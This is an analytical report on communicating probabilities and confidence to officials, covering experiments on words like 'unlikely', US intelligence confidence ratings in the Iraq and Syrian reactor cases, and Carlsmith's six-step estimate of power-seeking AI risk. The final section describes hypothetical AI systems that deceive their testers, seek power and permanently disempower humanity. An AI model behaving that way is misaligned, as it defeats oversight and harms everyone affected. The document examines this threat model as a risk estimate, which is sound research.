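If printing numbers beside the words helps, the words themselves may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, which gave the chance that half of them would survive (or, for some participants, die) in words, in numbers, or in both. Before the forecast, participants saw NATO's scale, a third set of definitions on which "likely" means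 60–90% and "unlikely" 10–40%.

When the forecast used only words, 40% of best estimates fell in the right band. When it used numbers, 69% did, with or without words alongside them.

Participants who saw forecasts with only words gave a median estimate of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just seen NATO's definitions. About 37% of them answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. Phrases like "half of these civilians" in the forecasts may have nudged people towards 50%, but they had little effect of this kind when the forecast included numbers.

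An answer of 50% can also mean "I don't know". About 11% of the word-only group put their best estimate at 50% and gave virtually no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people don't translate probability words into numbers at all. When the researchers excluded everyone who answered about 50%, the medians for both words moved into NATO's bands. So the average pull towards the middle seems to come both from people who read the word as somewhat weaker than intended and from people who take no number from it.

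Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations should use numbers instead of words. They also point out that combining the two can mislead readers. In "unlikely (10–40%)", the range defines the word, but a reader may think it is the analyst's estimate for this particular event. Her actual estimate may be narrower, such as 15–20%, and she could give it directly if she didn't have to define a fixed term.

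In studies by Wintle and colleagues and by Mandel and Irwin, people with weaker numerical skills agreed less with the official definitions of probability words, so a scale of defined words does not remove their difficulty. These results give little support to the argument, often made by organisations, that words are better because many readers struggle with numbers. A better reason to hesitate before using a number is that it can seem to rest on more evidence than it does. That risk is serious for AI forecasts, and these studies did not measure it.

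### What readers infer from "unlikely"

Most official scales use negative terms for low probabilities. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants to see what readers take from such terms besides a low probability. They compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small probability" and "a small possibility". The positive phrases draw attention to the chance that the event will happen, while the negative ones draw attention to the chance that it won't.

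In the first experiment, 301 UK residents interpreted "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" as similar probabilities, 19% and 15% on average. But when they completed a sentence about a flood, 91% of those who read "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…" chose a reason against flooding, such as the area being far from the river. Only 21% of those who read "there is a small possibility" did so.

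Participants then imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist used one of the phrases to describe the chance of a 3°C temperature rise. When the scientist said "unlikely", 53% of participants thought that this scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% when the scientist said "a small possibility".

The researchers also showed people a graph of projected sea-level rise and asked them to pick an amount that fitted the phrase. For "unlikely", 61% picked an amount outside the range of the projections, compared with 23% for "a small possibility". In a second experiment, with 481 people and a simpler graph of how many models projected each amount, the figures were 60% and 11%. Most participants understood the graph, so many of them seem to have taken "unlikely" to describe an outcome that no model predicts.

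"Unlikely" suggests dispute because people often use it to correct someone who has given a higher figure. In earlier work that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone else had just estimated 50%, and "a chance" if the other estimate was 10%.

In the third experiment, 414 people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast and how solid the evidence was. "A small possibility" led to higher ratings of agreement than "unlikely" for both a temperature forecast and a rainfall forecast. Ratings of evidence were also higher for temperature, but the difference for rainfall was not statistically significant.

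The fifth experiment is the most useful for anyone choosing between formats. A sample of 802 people, matched to the UK population on gender, age and politics, read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about global warming of 3°C:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the event happening | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
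| There is a small probability it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range had a similar effect to the positive phrase. Saying that an event was likely not to happen worked no better than saying it was "unlikely".

In the fifth experiment, concern did not differ significantly between the four versions, although the researchers had expected it to. In the sixth, with 873 people, participants who read "a small probability" were more concerned about climate change than those who read "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues write that "unlikely" consistently reduced concern, which is too strong given the result of the fifth experiment. They also cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate an area after reading that a landslide was "unlikely" than after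 reading that it had "a small probability".

This matters for claims about AI catastrophe because most estimates that officials hear are well below 50%. Under either the IPCC's rules or the American ones, a writer would describe a 10% chance of human extinction with a negative term. The writer would mean only to state a likelihood, but a reader might also conclude that experts dispute the claim, that the evidence is poor, and that the outcome falls outside what the models support. The first two are judgements about confidence, so the term would blur the distinction between likelihood and confidence that the two scales are meant to preserve.

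In AI, however, experts do disagree, and the evidence for some steps is thin. A reader who inferred this from "unlikely" would be right, even though the word only expresses a probability. Readers of the 10–33% version thought that 62 out of 100 scientists would agree with it, and a bare "10–20% chance of catastrophe" could similarly suggest more consensus than exists. Writers who replace "unlikely" with a number therefore still need to describe the evidence and agreement separately.

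### Misreading the word or doubting the claim?

A reader may understand the word and still give an estimate outside the band. Researchers ask what the authors meant, but a participant who thinks heatwaves are a natural fluctuation may answer with her own view. After the 2014 study, Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that some people may be unable to suppress their beliefs completely, even though the researchers had stressed that they were not asking for opinions.

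Many people give answers outside the printed range, which supports his view. Someone who answers 70% after reading "very likely (greater than 90%)" has just seen the definition, so vocabulary cannot be the only problem. In the 2012 and 2014 studies, answers also varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change. The 2009 study found no consistent pattern of this kind, but its sample was much smaller.

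Other evidence suggests that the words themselves are the problem. Harris and colleagues gave participants no event to have beliefs about, but the participants' estimates were still far from the IPCC's bands. Wintle and colleagues asked about the American terms both in intelligence statements and alone, and the average estimates were similar. "Likely" averaged 73% in the statements and 75% alone, while "unlikely" averaged 29% and 22%. They also found no link between participants' politics and their best estimates.

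Both explanations are probably right, to degrees that depend on the subject. Many people have firm prior views about the climate, but few have them about the specific forecasts in intelligence reports. AI catastrophe seems closer to the climate case, because people who have heard of it often find it either obvious or absurd. A legislator who finds it absurd may remember "a 10% chance" as a polite way of saying "practically none".

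In the sixth experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement among scientists mainly when participants already expected the projected warming. They seem to have thought that a scientist who called such warming unlikely must disagree with the others. When the projected warming was greater than participants expected, the choice of phrase made little or no difference. An official who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched is in a similar position, so better wording may do little to change that official's view of the experts.

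The severity of an event can also change how people read these words, but the direction is uncertain. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was very bad. But in *Communicating uncertainty* (Patt and Dessai, 2005), students who were told that an event in Boston was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" tended to choose lower probabilities for a hurricane than for an early snowfall, as if they were correcting for a forecaster's exaggeration. If officials make the same correction for warnings about extinction, they will underestimate the risk whenever the author has used the words as defined.

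### Do officials read the terms better?

Nearly all of these participants were students, online volunteers or people in parks. A minister has advisers who can explain a term, and a civil servant may read such reports every week. Juanchich and colleagues acknowledge that their findings still need to be tested on policy-makers.

The best available evidence on people closer to policy comes from Patt and Dessai, who questioned 123 people at the UN climate conference in Milan in 2003. They included national delegates, researchers, campaigners, business representatives and journalists. Some played an IPCC author and chose words for a 10% chance. Others played a policy-maker and chose a probability range for "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". The event was either a wave of avalanches that would destroy several hundred Alpine towns or a spread of harmless mosquitoes.

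The conference participants did no better than the students. When the researchers converted every answer to the midpoint of its band, the students averaged 20% and the conference participants 29%. An even split between the two correct answers would have averaged 13.5%. National delegates did not differ significantly from the other participants. The severity of the event affected the conference participants' answers less than the students', and the effect was not statistically significant.

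Having read the IPCC's report made no significant difference either. Of the 123 respondents, 75 said they had read at least part of the science volume or its summary, both of which define the terms, and they were slightly less likely to answer correctly than the 48 who had not. The survey is small and more than twenty years old, and it does not show how a minister would read a sentence with an adviser present. But Wintle and colleagues cite similar findings about weather forecasters, who are trained to attach numbers to particular phrases and whose interpretations still vary with context as much as other people's. Familiarity with a subject, or even with the official definitions, does not seem to be enough to make people use those definitions.

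## Do decision-makers keep confidence and likelihood apart?

US intelligence agencies have given presidents and senior officials both likelihoods and confidence levels for about twenty years, so their experience is a good test of whether decision-makers can use two scales. Senior readers complained that the confidence levels confused them, and in experiments both lay readers and professional analysts mixed up the two scales. People seem to do better when a writer names the specific weaknesses in the evidence instead of summing them up in one word.

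### From the Iraq estimate to a rule about sentences

The agencies had tried two scales once before. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, began to put a percentage and a letter beside judgements in some of its reports. The percentage gave the probability that the judgement was valid, and the letter gave the analyst's confidence in the sources, from A for high to C for low. DIA then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014). DIA dropped the letters that July and kept the percentages for at least another year.

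Confidence became a serious issue after the US intelligence agencies' joint estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002. The agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. The United States invaded the following year, and the search for the weapons failed.

Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "high confidence" could have meant that the claim was 90% likely to be true, or that the analysts put the chance nearer 60% and mostly agreed with the judgement. Those readings have very different implications for a decision to go to war, but there was little discussion of the difference at the time. The nuclear claim relied on circumstantial evidence, which analysts interpreted in the light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour, and the published reports did not make clear how much the claim depended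 on that interpretation. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, thought the analysts' biggest mistake was that they "did not rigorously ask themselves how confident they were", rather than that they reached the wrong conclusion.

In 2004 Congress required evaluators by law to check whether intelligence reports properly express "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, then began printing a box of definitions in those estimates. High confidence generally meant that the information was high-quality, or that the nature of the question allowed a solid judgement. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts had serious concerns about a source.

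*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a different definition, in which high confidence generally requires good information from multiple sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to counting sources because one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction.

The first version of ICD 203, the 2007 directive on analytic standards, required analysts to state and explain their confidence but did not define "confidence". All the agencies gave most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. One analyst suggested in an internal discussion that they were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

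Senior readers were frustrated too. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, responded by requiring separate statements of probability and confidence in the council's reports and the President's Daily Brief. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended the rule to all the agencies. ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence, "to avoid confusion". An analyst may write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and then say in a new sentence that she has moderate confidence in this judgement, and why. IPCC reports that give both ratings often put them in the same sentence, with the confidence level in brackets at the end.

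### Why the confusion persisted

Putting confidence and likelihood in separate sentences did not end the confusion, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff. The paper was written in about 2019, and ODNI released it in 2024. By the time it was written, the council had hired a contractor to work out what confidence levels represented, a working group had looked for better methods, and several agencies had issued new guidance, some as late as December 2018.

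The paper describes the problem as partly conceptual, because the same factors affect both ratings. If three good sources all report that an army is preparing to invade, an analyst will consider an invasion more probable and be more confident in her estimate. Readers then struggle to see what the confidence rating adds. Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" for most reports, so readers could learn little from the rating.

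The paper sets out four options. The agencies could reinforce the current system by agreeing on clear definitions, preferably after a trial that allowed for failure. They could refine it by rebuilding the concept of confidence, which came from statistics and may not suit judgements that involve little calculation. They could replace confidence levels with something else, or they could do nothing. The paper leaves the choice to readers but suggests that the concept itself may be at fault, in which case clearer guidance would not be enough. ODNI has since amended ICD 203 but kept the separation rule.

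These complaints do not show how many officials misread a confidence level or made a worse decision as a result. Measuring that would require experiments, and those done so far have mostly tested people less senior than the officials who complained.

### What a confidence level does to an estimate

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 70%. If she has high confidence in that estimate, a reader might reasonably think the evidence supports a chance between 65% and 75%. If she has low confidence, the reader might widen the range to 50–90%, but should keep it centred on 70%, because that is still her best estimate.

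Readers do not seem to keep confidence and likelihood apart. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Both the analysts and the other participants consistently confused probability with confidence. When participants gave the range they thought a confidence term implied, the term affected the range's location more than its width. Forty-one analysts is a small sample, but the result is worrying because analysts have to write these statements as well as read them.

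Climate experts also let one scale affect the other. In a 2018 survey, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what probability ranges they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with high or medium confidence. Under the IPCC's rules "very unlikely" means 0–10% at either confidence level, but the authors' ranges were about 3 percentage points wider with medium confidence. Fewer of them also fell inside the official bands:

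| Combination | Ranges inside the official band |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

With medium confidence, both ends of the ranges moved towards 50%, so the ranges did not simply widen. The top of the range for "likely" fell along with the bottom. The authors seem to have treated medium confidence partly as a reason to make the likelihood less extreme.

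Unfamiliarity with the rules probably doesn't explain much of this. Between 64% and 87% of respondents in each of the main disciplines said they were familiar or very familiar with the guidance, although many people skipped questions and the authors who took part may not be typical. Even so, respondents did not always follow the guidance. IPCC authors are supposed to give no confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% declined to give one in that case. One author rejected the confidence scale and reported only evidence and agreement, because "I do not believe they can be squashed into a single confidence statement".

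Readers who move an estimate towards 50% because it is labelled "low confidence" may count the same doubt twice. An analyst with thin evidence of a coup may already have lowered her estimate from 85% to 70% for that reason. If she adds "low confidence" and her reader lowers the figure again to 60%, the reader will underestimate the risk. When the probability is small, moving it towards 50% raises it instead. A minister told of "a 10% chance of catastrophe, with low confidence" will overestimate the risk if he makes this adjustment, or underestimate it if he takes "low confidence" to mean "probably not".

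Some adjustment would be fair if analysts habitually exaggerated, but researchers disagree about whether they do. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) recounts that political psychologists often claim national security officials are too certain of their judgements. Other scholars think that a professional culture of avoiding analytic risks makes them too cautious. A reader who wants to correct for exaggeration needs the analyst's past record, which a confidence level does not provide.

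### Three parts of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence level hides three different things that a decision-maker may want to know:

| Part of confidence | What it describes | Example of low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How far the estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on prior beliefs | A juror is sure of a defendant's guilt because of a stereotype |
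| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely sensible estimates could differ | Climate scientists run rigorous models and get substantially different results |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much further study might change the estimate in the time available | A forecaster must predict an election the day before a large poll comes out |

These three parts can vary separately. The juror in the first example may see no room for reasonable disagreement, even though his evidence is poor. The climate scientists in the second have plenty of good evidence but still disagree. The IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement correspond roughly to the first two parts. The IPCC has no scale for the third, although a government deciding whether to wait needs to know how much it could learn by waiting.

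Analysts can in principle express all three parts using what Friedman and Zeckhauser call second-order uncertainty. An analyst who says 60% might think that 55% and 65% are almost as credible, and that 20% is hardly credible. Her range of reasonable opinion is the spread of those estimates. The reliability of her evidence depends on how much the spread would change if she had started with no leaning. Responsiveness is the spread of estimates she thinks she might hold after more study.

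To find out whether decision-makers use these distinctions, the researchers surveyed 223 officers and officials at the National War College, where mid-career national security professionals study. The response rate was 88%, and about a third of the participants came from civilian agencies. Each participant considered three proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel after a reported terrorist plot.

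In the hostage scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. They also reported little or a large amount of reliable evidence, minimal or significant disagreement, and whether their assessment could change substantially with more investigation. These statements varied at random. On seven-point scales, participants rated whether decision-makers should approve the proposal or gather more information first, and whether it would be ethically problematic or hard to defend in public.

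Participants were significantly more willing to approve a proposal when the probability was higher, when the analysts agreed, and when further study was unlikely to change the estimate. More reliable evidence also seemed to help, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The prospect of new information mattered most for the question of delay, where its effect was twice as large as on any other rating. These were the average ratings for gathering more information first:

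| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants became much more willing to act only when the analysts both agreed and expected to learn little more. The rating in that case was 4.31, which is 0.70 lower than when the analysts disagreed significantly and 0.88 lower than when the estimate could change. These effects are moderate, a little under half of the typical spread in people's answers.

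A second experiment tested whether people without training could rate the three parts of confidence in their own forecasts. A thousand people recruited online each answered ten questions about politics, such as how likely Britain was to formally leave the European Union by the end of 2016. After giving a probability, they rated on five-point scales whether they had reliable information, whether reasonable people could disagree, and whether further study could change their answer.

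Participants gave all three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and in 25% of cases at least two of the ratings differed by three points or more. Correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.53. The differences were consistent from one person to another. For example, when forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the presidency, participants tended to report unusually good evidence and little prospect of changing their minds, but also unusually wide scope for reasonable disagreement. This pattern held after adjusting for how close each forecast was to 50%.

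These results are more consistent with Irwin and Mandel's than they first appear. Irwin and Mandel tested general confidence terms, while the war college participants read specific statements about evidence, disagreement and further study. A statement such as "our analysts disagree, and another month would not help" is easier to use than "moderate confidence".

But the war college experiment does not show that readers kept those statements separate from the likelihood, because it did not measure what probability they believed after reading the scenario. Someone who read "75%" and "little reliable evidence" may have lowered the figure to 60% and opposed the raid for that reason. The online experiment is better evidence that people can separate the concepts, but its participants rated their own forecasts, which is closer to an analyst's job than a minister's.

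### The Syrian reactor

The university paper calls it "nonsensical" for an analyst to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then add that she has low confidence in this judgement. In the summer of 2007, the CIA director told President George W. Bush something very similar.

The subject was a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Michael Hayden, the director, gave Bush a separate confidence level for each of four claims, according to an account by the journalist Bob Woodward that Hayden (2011) quotes:

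| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on a reactor programme for ten years | High |
| North Korea built the reactor | Medium |
| The reactor is part of a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

Hayden did not mean that the last claim was improbable. In a memoir that Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, he recalls saying "Of course it is" when he told Bush that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But the CIA could not find the rest of the programme, neither a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel nor any work on a weapon.

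A judgement can be nearly certain and still have low confidence, depending on which part of confidence is low. The combination makes sense if the low part is the reliability of the evidence. Hayden, for example, could infer the reactor's purpose from its design and secrecy without direct evidence of a bomb programme.

A wide range of reasonable opinion is much harder to reconcile with near-certainty. Suppose an analyst says 97%, and that this is the average of all the estimates she thinks might be right, weighted by how credible she finds each one. She can then give at most 6% of the weight to estimates of 50% or lower. Even if all the remaining weight went to 100%, the average would be:

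0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 100% = 97%

Any more weight on the low estimates would pull the average below 97%. Likewise, if she sees a greater than 6% chance that further study will lower her estimate to 50% or less, her estimate should already be below 97%. So the university paper is right about two of the three parts of confidence but wrong about the third, the reliability of evidence.

Estimates of AI catastrophe are usually less extreme, which leaves more room for doubt of every kind. Someone who says 10% could put up to 20% of the weight on a probability of 50%, with the remaining 80% on a probability of zero. The 10% would then be an average of two very different views, which a decision-maker would want to know.

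Bush decided not to bomb the reactor. In Hayden's account, the president said his pre-emption policy required an imminent threat, which was very difficult to show with low confidence in a weapons programme. On that account, Bush understood the distinction between confidence and likelihood and wanted better evidence before attacking. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, he told the Israeli prime minister that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Hayden thought he had just told Bush that it was one. Bush may have taken "low confidence" to mean that the agencies were not really making the claim, or he may have wanted a statement he could defend in public.

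Other reasons to wait were that analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and that they had ways to learn more about it in the meantime. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that in April 2008 US officials publicly described it as intended to produce plutonium for nuclear weapons. When intelligence officials told Congress that they had only low confidence in a weapons programme, the Los Angeles Times' *Cloak and stagger* called this "linguistic fumbling".

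The low rating may also have been a way to influence the president. Woodward, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2011), wrote that Hayden later told others he had shaped the briefing to discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak. Even an honest adviser can choose whether to stress "of course it is" or "low confidence", and that choice can push the decision either way. Advisers on AI risk have the same choice when they think a catastrophe is fairly probable but the evidence is thin.

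### Should low confidence delay a decision?

The classical view, from expected-utility theory, is that confidence should not affect a single bet. A decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. A weakly supported 30% therefore justifies the same action as a well-supported 30%, unless there is something to gain by waiting.

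Suppose a new technology has a 30% chance of a failure that would cost £100 million, and a £20 million safeguard would prevent it. Doing nothing has an expected cost of £30 million, so the government should buy the safeguard. If the 30% comes from hundreds of similar cases, another study would be a waste of money.

Now suppose that the 30% is an average of two theories that seem equally plausible, one of which implies a 10% chance of failure and the other 50%. A £2 million study would show which theory is right. If the answer is 50%, the government buys the safeguard for £20 million. If it is 10%, the government accepts an expected loss of £10 million instead. The expected cost of studying first is therefore:

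£2m + 0.5 × £20m + 0.5 × £10m = £17m

That is £3 million less than the cost of buying the safeguard immediately. Low confidence has changed the best decision, but only because the government can do the study before anything goes wrong. If waiting added more than £3 million to the expected damage, or if no study could distinguish the theories, the government should buy the safeguard immediately.

A minister can therefore ask "What could we learn, and by when?", which is more useful than "How confident are you?" *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (2013) describes a way to answer it. When people feel unsure about a probability, they name the unknown events it depends on and estimate the probability under each outcome. A forecaster might give a football team an 80% chance of winning if its best striker is fit and 30% if he is not. With a 40% chance that he is fit,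 the team's overall chance is 50%, and the forecaster now knows it is worth finding out whether the striker is fit.

President Obama's search for Osama bin Laden followed much the same logic. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told him that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and the risk was growing that the people inside would notice the surveillance or leave. Advisers still disagreed widely about whether bin Laden was there. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, and Morell put it at 60%.

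When Obama asked why, Morell explained that the counterterrorism team trusted its methods after recent successes, while his own experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that the evidence was less reliable and the analysts less certain than for al-Kibar, but that there was little more to learn and waiting had become risky.

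Critics of the expected-utility view think that a government sometimes owes people good evidence for an action, even if the action has the highest expected utility. Criminal courts exclude hearsay, and most American juries must be unanimous to convict, even if a defendant is very probably guilty. Some scholars apply a similar standard to pre-emptive war and argue that the speculative case against Iraq did not meet it. A defender of expected utility could reply that the calculation should already include bad outcomes such as punishing innocent people and losing public trust. That reply is fair, but even on this view the quality of the evidence can matter to a decision, because a government that acts on a hunch will find it harder to keep the public's trust.

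The amount of evidence a government demands before acting should depend on what it plans to do. Bombing another country kills people and may start a war, so Bush had good reason to want more than an inference about the reactor's purpose. A rule that AI developers must test their systems before release also burdens people, but much less, and a legislature can repeal it. Low confidence is a weaker objection to that sort of precaution than to a measure that would be very harmful, expensive or hard to reverse, particularly if the tests would produce some of the missing evidence. However, waiting for better evidence may also have results that the government can't reverse.

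## What do multi-step AI risk arguments claim, and does dividing them into steps distort the total?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for an AI catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get a total of about 5% by 2070. Others who have since worked through the same argument reached totals from practically zero to more than 77%. Some critics blame the method, because dividing any event into enough steps will make it look improbable. This error is real but explains only part of the disagreement.

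### Carlsmith's six steps

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. An APS system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what power over people would let it do. The worry is that such a system would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

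| Step | Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
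| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. It need not kill anyone, which is why step 6 is separate from step 5.

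Carlsmith based the 65% for step 1 on his own forecast of AI progress. He did not defend that forecast in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He had some doubt about step 2 because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work, without any single system that plans and understands power.

Step 3 is the hardest to judge because it compares two difficulties. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very hard because developers search for systems that score well on some measurable test, without directly controlling what goals those systems acquire. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he thought training strongly against power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, unless those systems actively deceived their testers.

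By step 4, developers are strongly tempted to release systems that would misbehave. Carlsmith still gave a 35% chance that damage would stay below $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, because smaller accidents would come first and companies would want to avoid large ones. Step 5 requires far more than step 4. He thought the world might "get its act together" after a trillion-dollar disaster. He said he had not thought much about step 6.

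He asked readers to put very little weight on any of these figures. When he used low and high guesses for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also called the 5% a lower bound because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe without all six steps being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. The total does not include the risk from people misusing AI. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the steps, so readers cannot tell from the report which estimates he had changed.

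### Which steps are out of date?

The estimates for the first two steps, 65% and 80%, are the most out of date and now look too low. AI companies already build and sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and they compete hard to make them more capable. A strict reader could still have slight doubts, because an APS system needs all three properties at once, and some other design might be more useful by the time such systems become feasible, which is the time that matters for step 2. Those doubts might justify an estimate of 90% or 95% for each step.

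If we treat both steps as certain and leave the other four alone, the total nearly doubles:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

This 9.9% is not Carlsmith's current estimate. The probabilities for the remaining steps should probably change too, because news about one step can change the right estimate for another. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about step 3 was that 50 years is a long time to learn how to align AI. If the systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time, and 40% may be too low.

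Steps 4 and 5 are still forecasts. No AI system has sought power in a way that caused a trillion dollars of damage, and nobody has seen how governments would respond if one did.

### Three totals from the same forecasters

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, about the six steps. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023 Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers.

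| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure given | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three steps, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Their disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen after companies deployed dangerous systems, and a reader who saw only "1%" and "5%" could not tell this.

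Their 1% is five times the product of their step figures, for two reasons. One is mathematical, since multiplying medians does not give the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might give two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

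The product of a group's median answers can also be higher than its median overall estimate. The superforecasters' individual answers in 2022 had medians of 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, while the median of their overall estimates was 0.3%. A product of medians is therefore an unreliable summary of what a group believes, and it has no consistent bias that a reader could correct for.

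The other reason is that some forecasters gave overall estimates that did not match their own steps. In 2022, one forecaster's step probabilities multiplied to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiplied to about 0.007%, with an overall estimate of 5%. These forecasters may have distrusted the multiplication, misread the conditions, or had a broader event in mind for the overall estimate. Most of the others gave overall estimates close to the product of their steps.

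Good Judgment also asked a supplementary question, which drew a median of 6%. The wording was very different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the other one. Good Judgment asked forecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, exists by 2070, and then to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of that AI.

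So the 6% is conditional on the technology arriving, covers another 130 years, and includes catastrophes that do not follow the six steps. The same forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and catastrophe follows by 2200. The later deadline and the extra routes could easily explain the remaining gap between 2.4% and 1%. It is odder that they gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 and AGI only 40%. The definitions differ, so both estimates can be right, but it is not obvious that they differ enough to explain a gap that large.

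The 40% for step 6 also needs careful interpretation, because that step is largely an ethical question. A forecaster might think that AI systems that took over would run a worthwhile world. A minister who considers any permanent loss of human control unacceptable should multiply only the first five steps, which gives 0.5% for the superforecasters instead of 0.2%.

### Same total, different reasons

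Separate figures for each step show where reviewers disagree, even when their totals match. Two of the academics and AI researchers who also reviewed the report, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer, both put the total at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were only 10% likely to be feasible by 2070, but that if they were, and the next two steps held, trillion-dollar damage was 95% likely and disempowerment after that 75% likely. The anonymous reviewer thought feasibility was 90% likely, but trillion-dollar damage only 10% likely given the earlier steps.

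If Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both learned that APS systems were feasible and changed no other estimates, Wallace's total would rise from 2% to about 17%, and the reviewer's from 2.3% to 2.5%. An official who had recorded only "2%" from each adviser would not know that recent progress should alarm Wallace far more than the reviewer.

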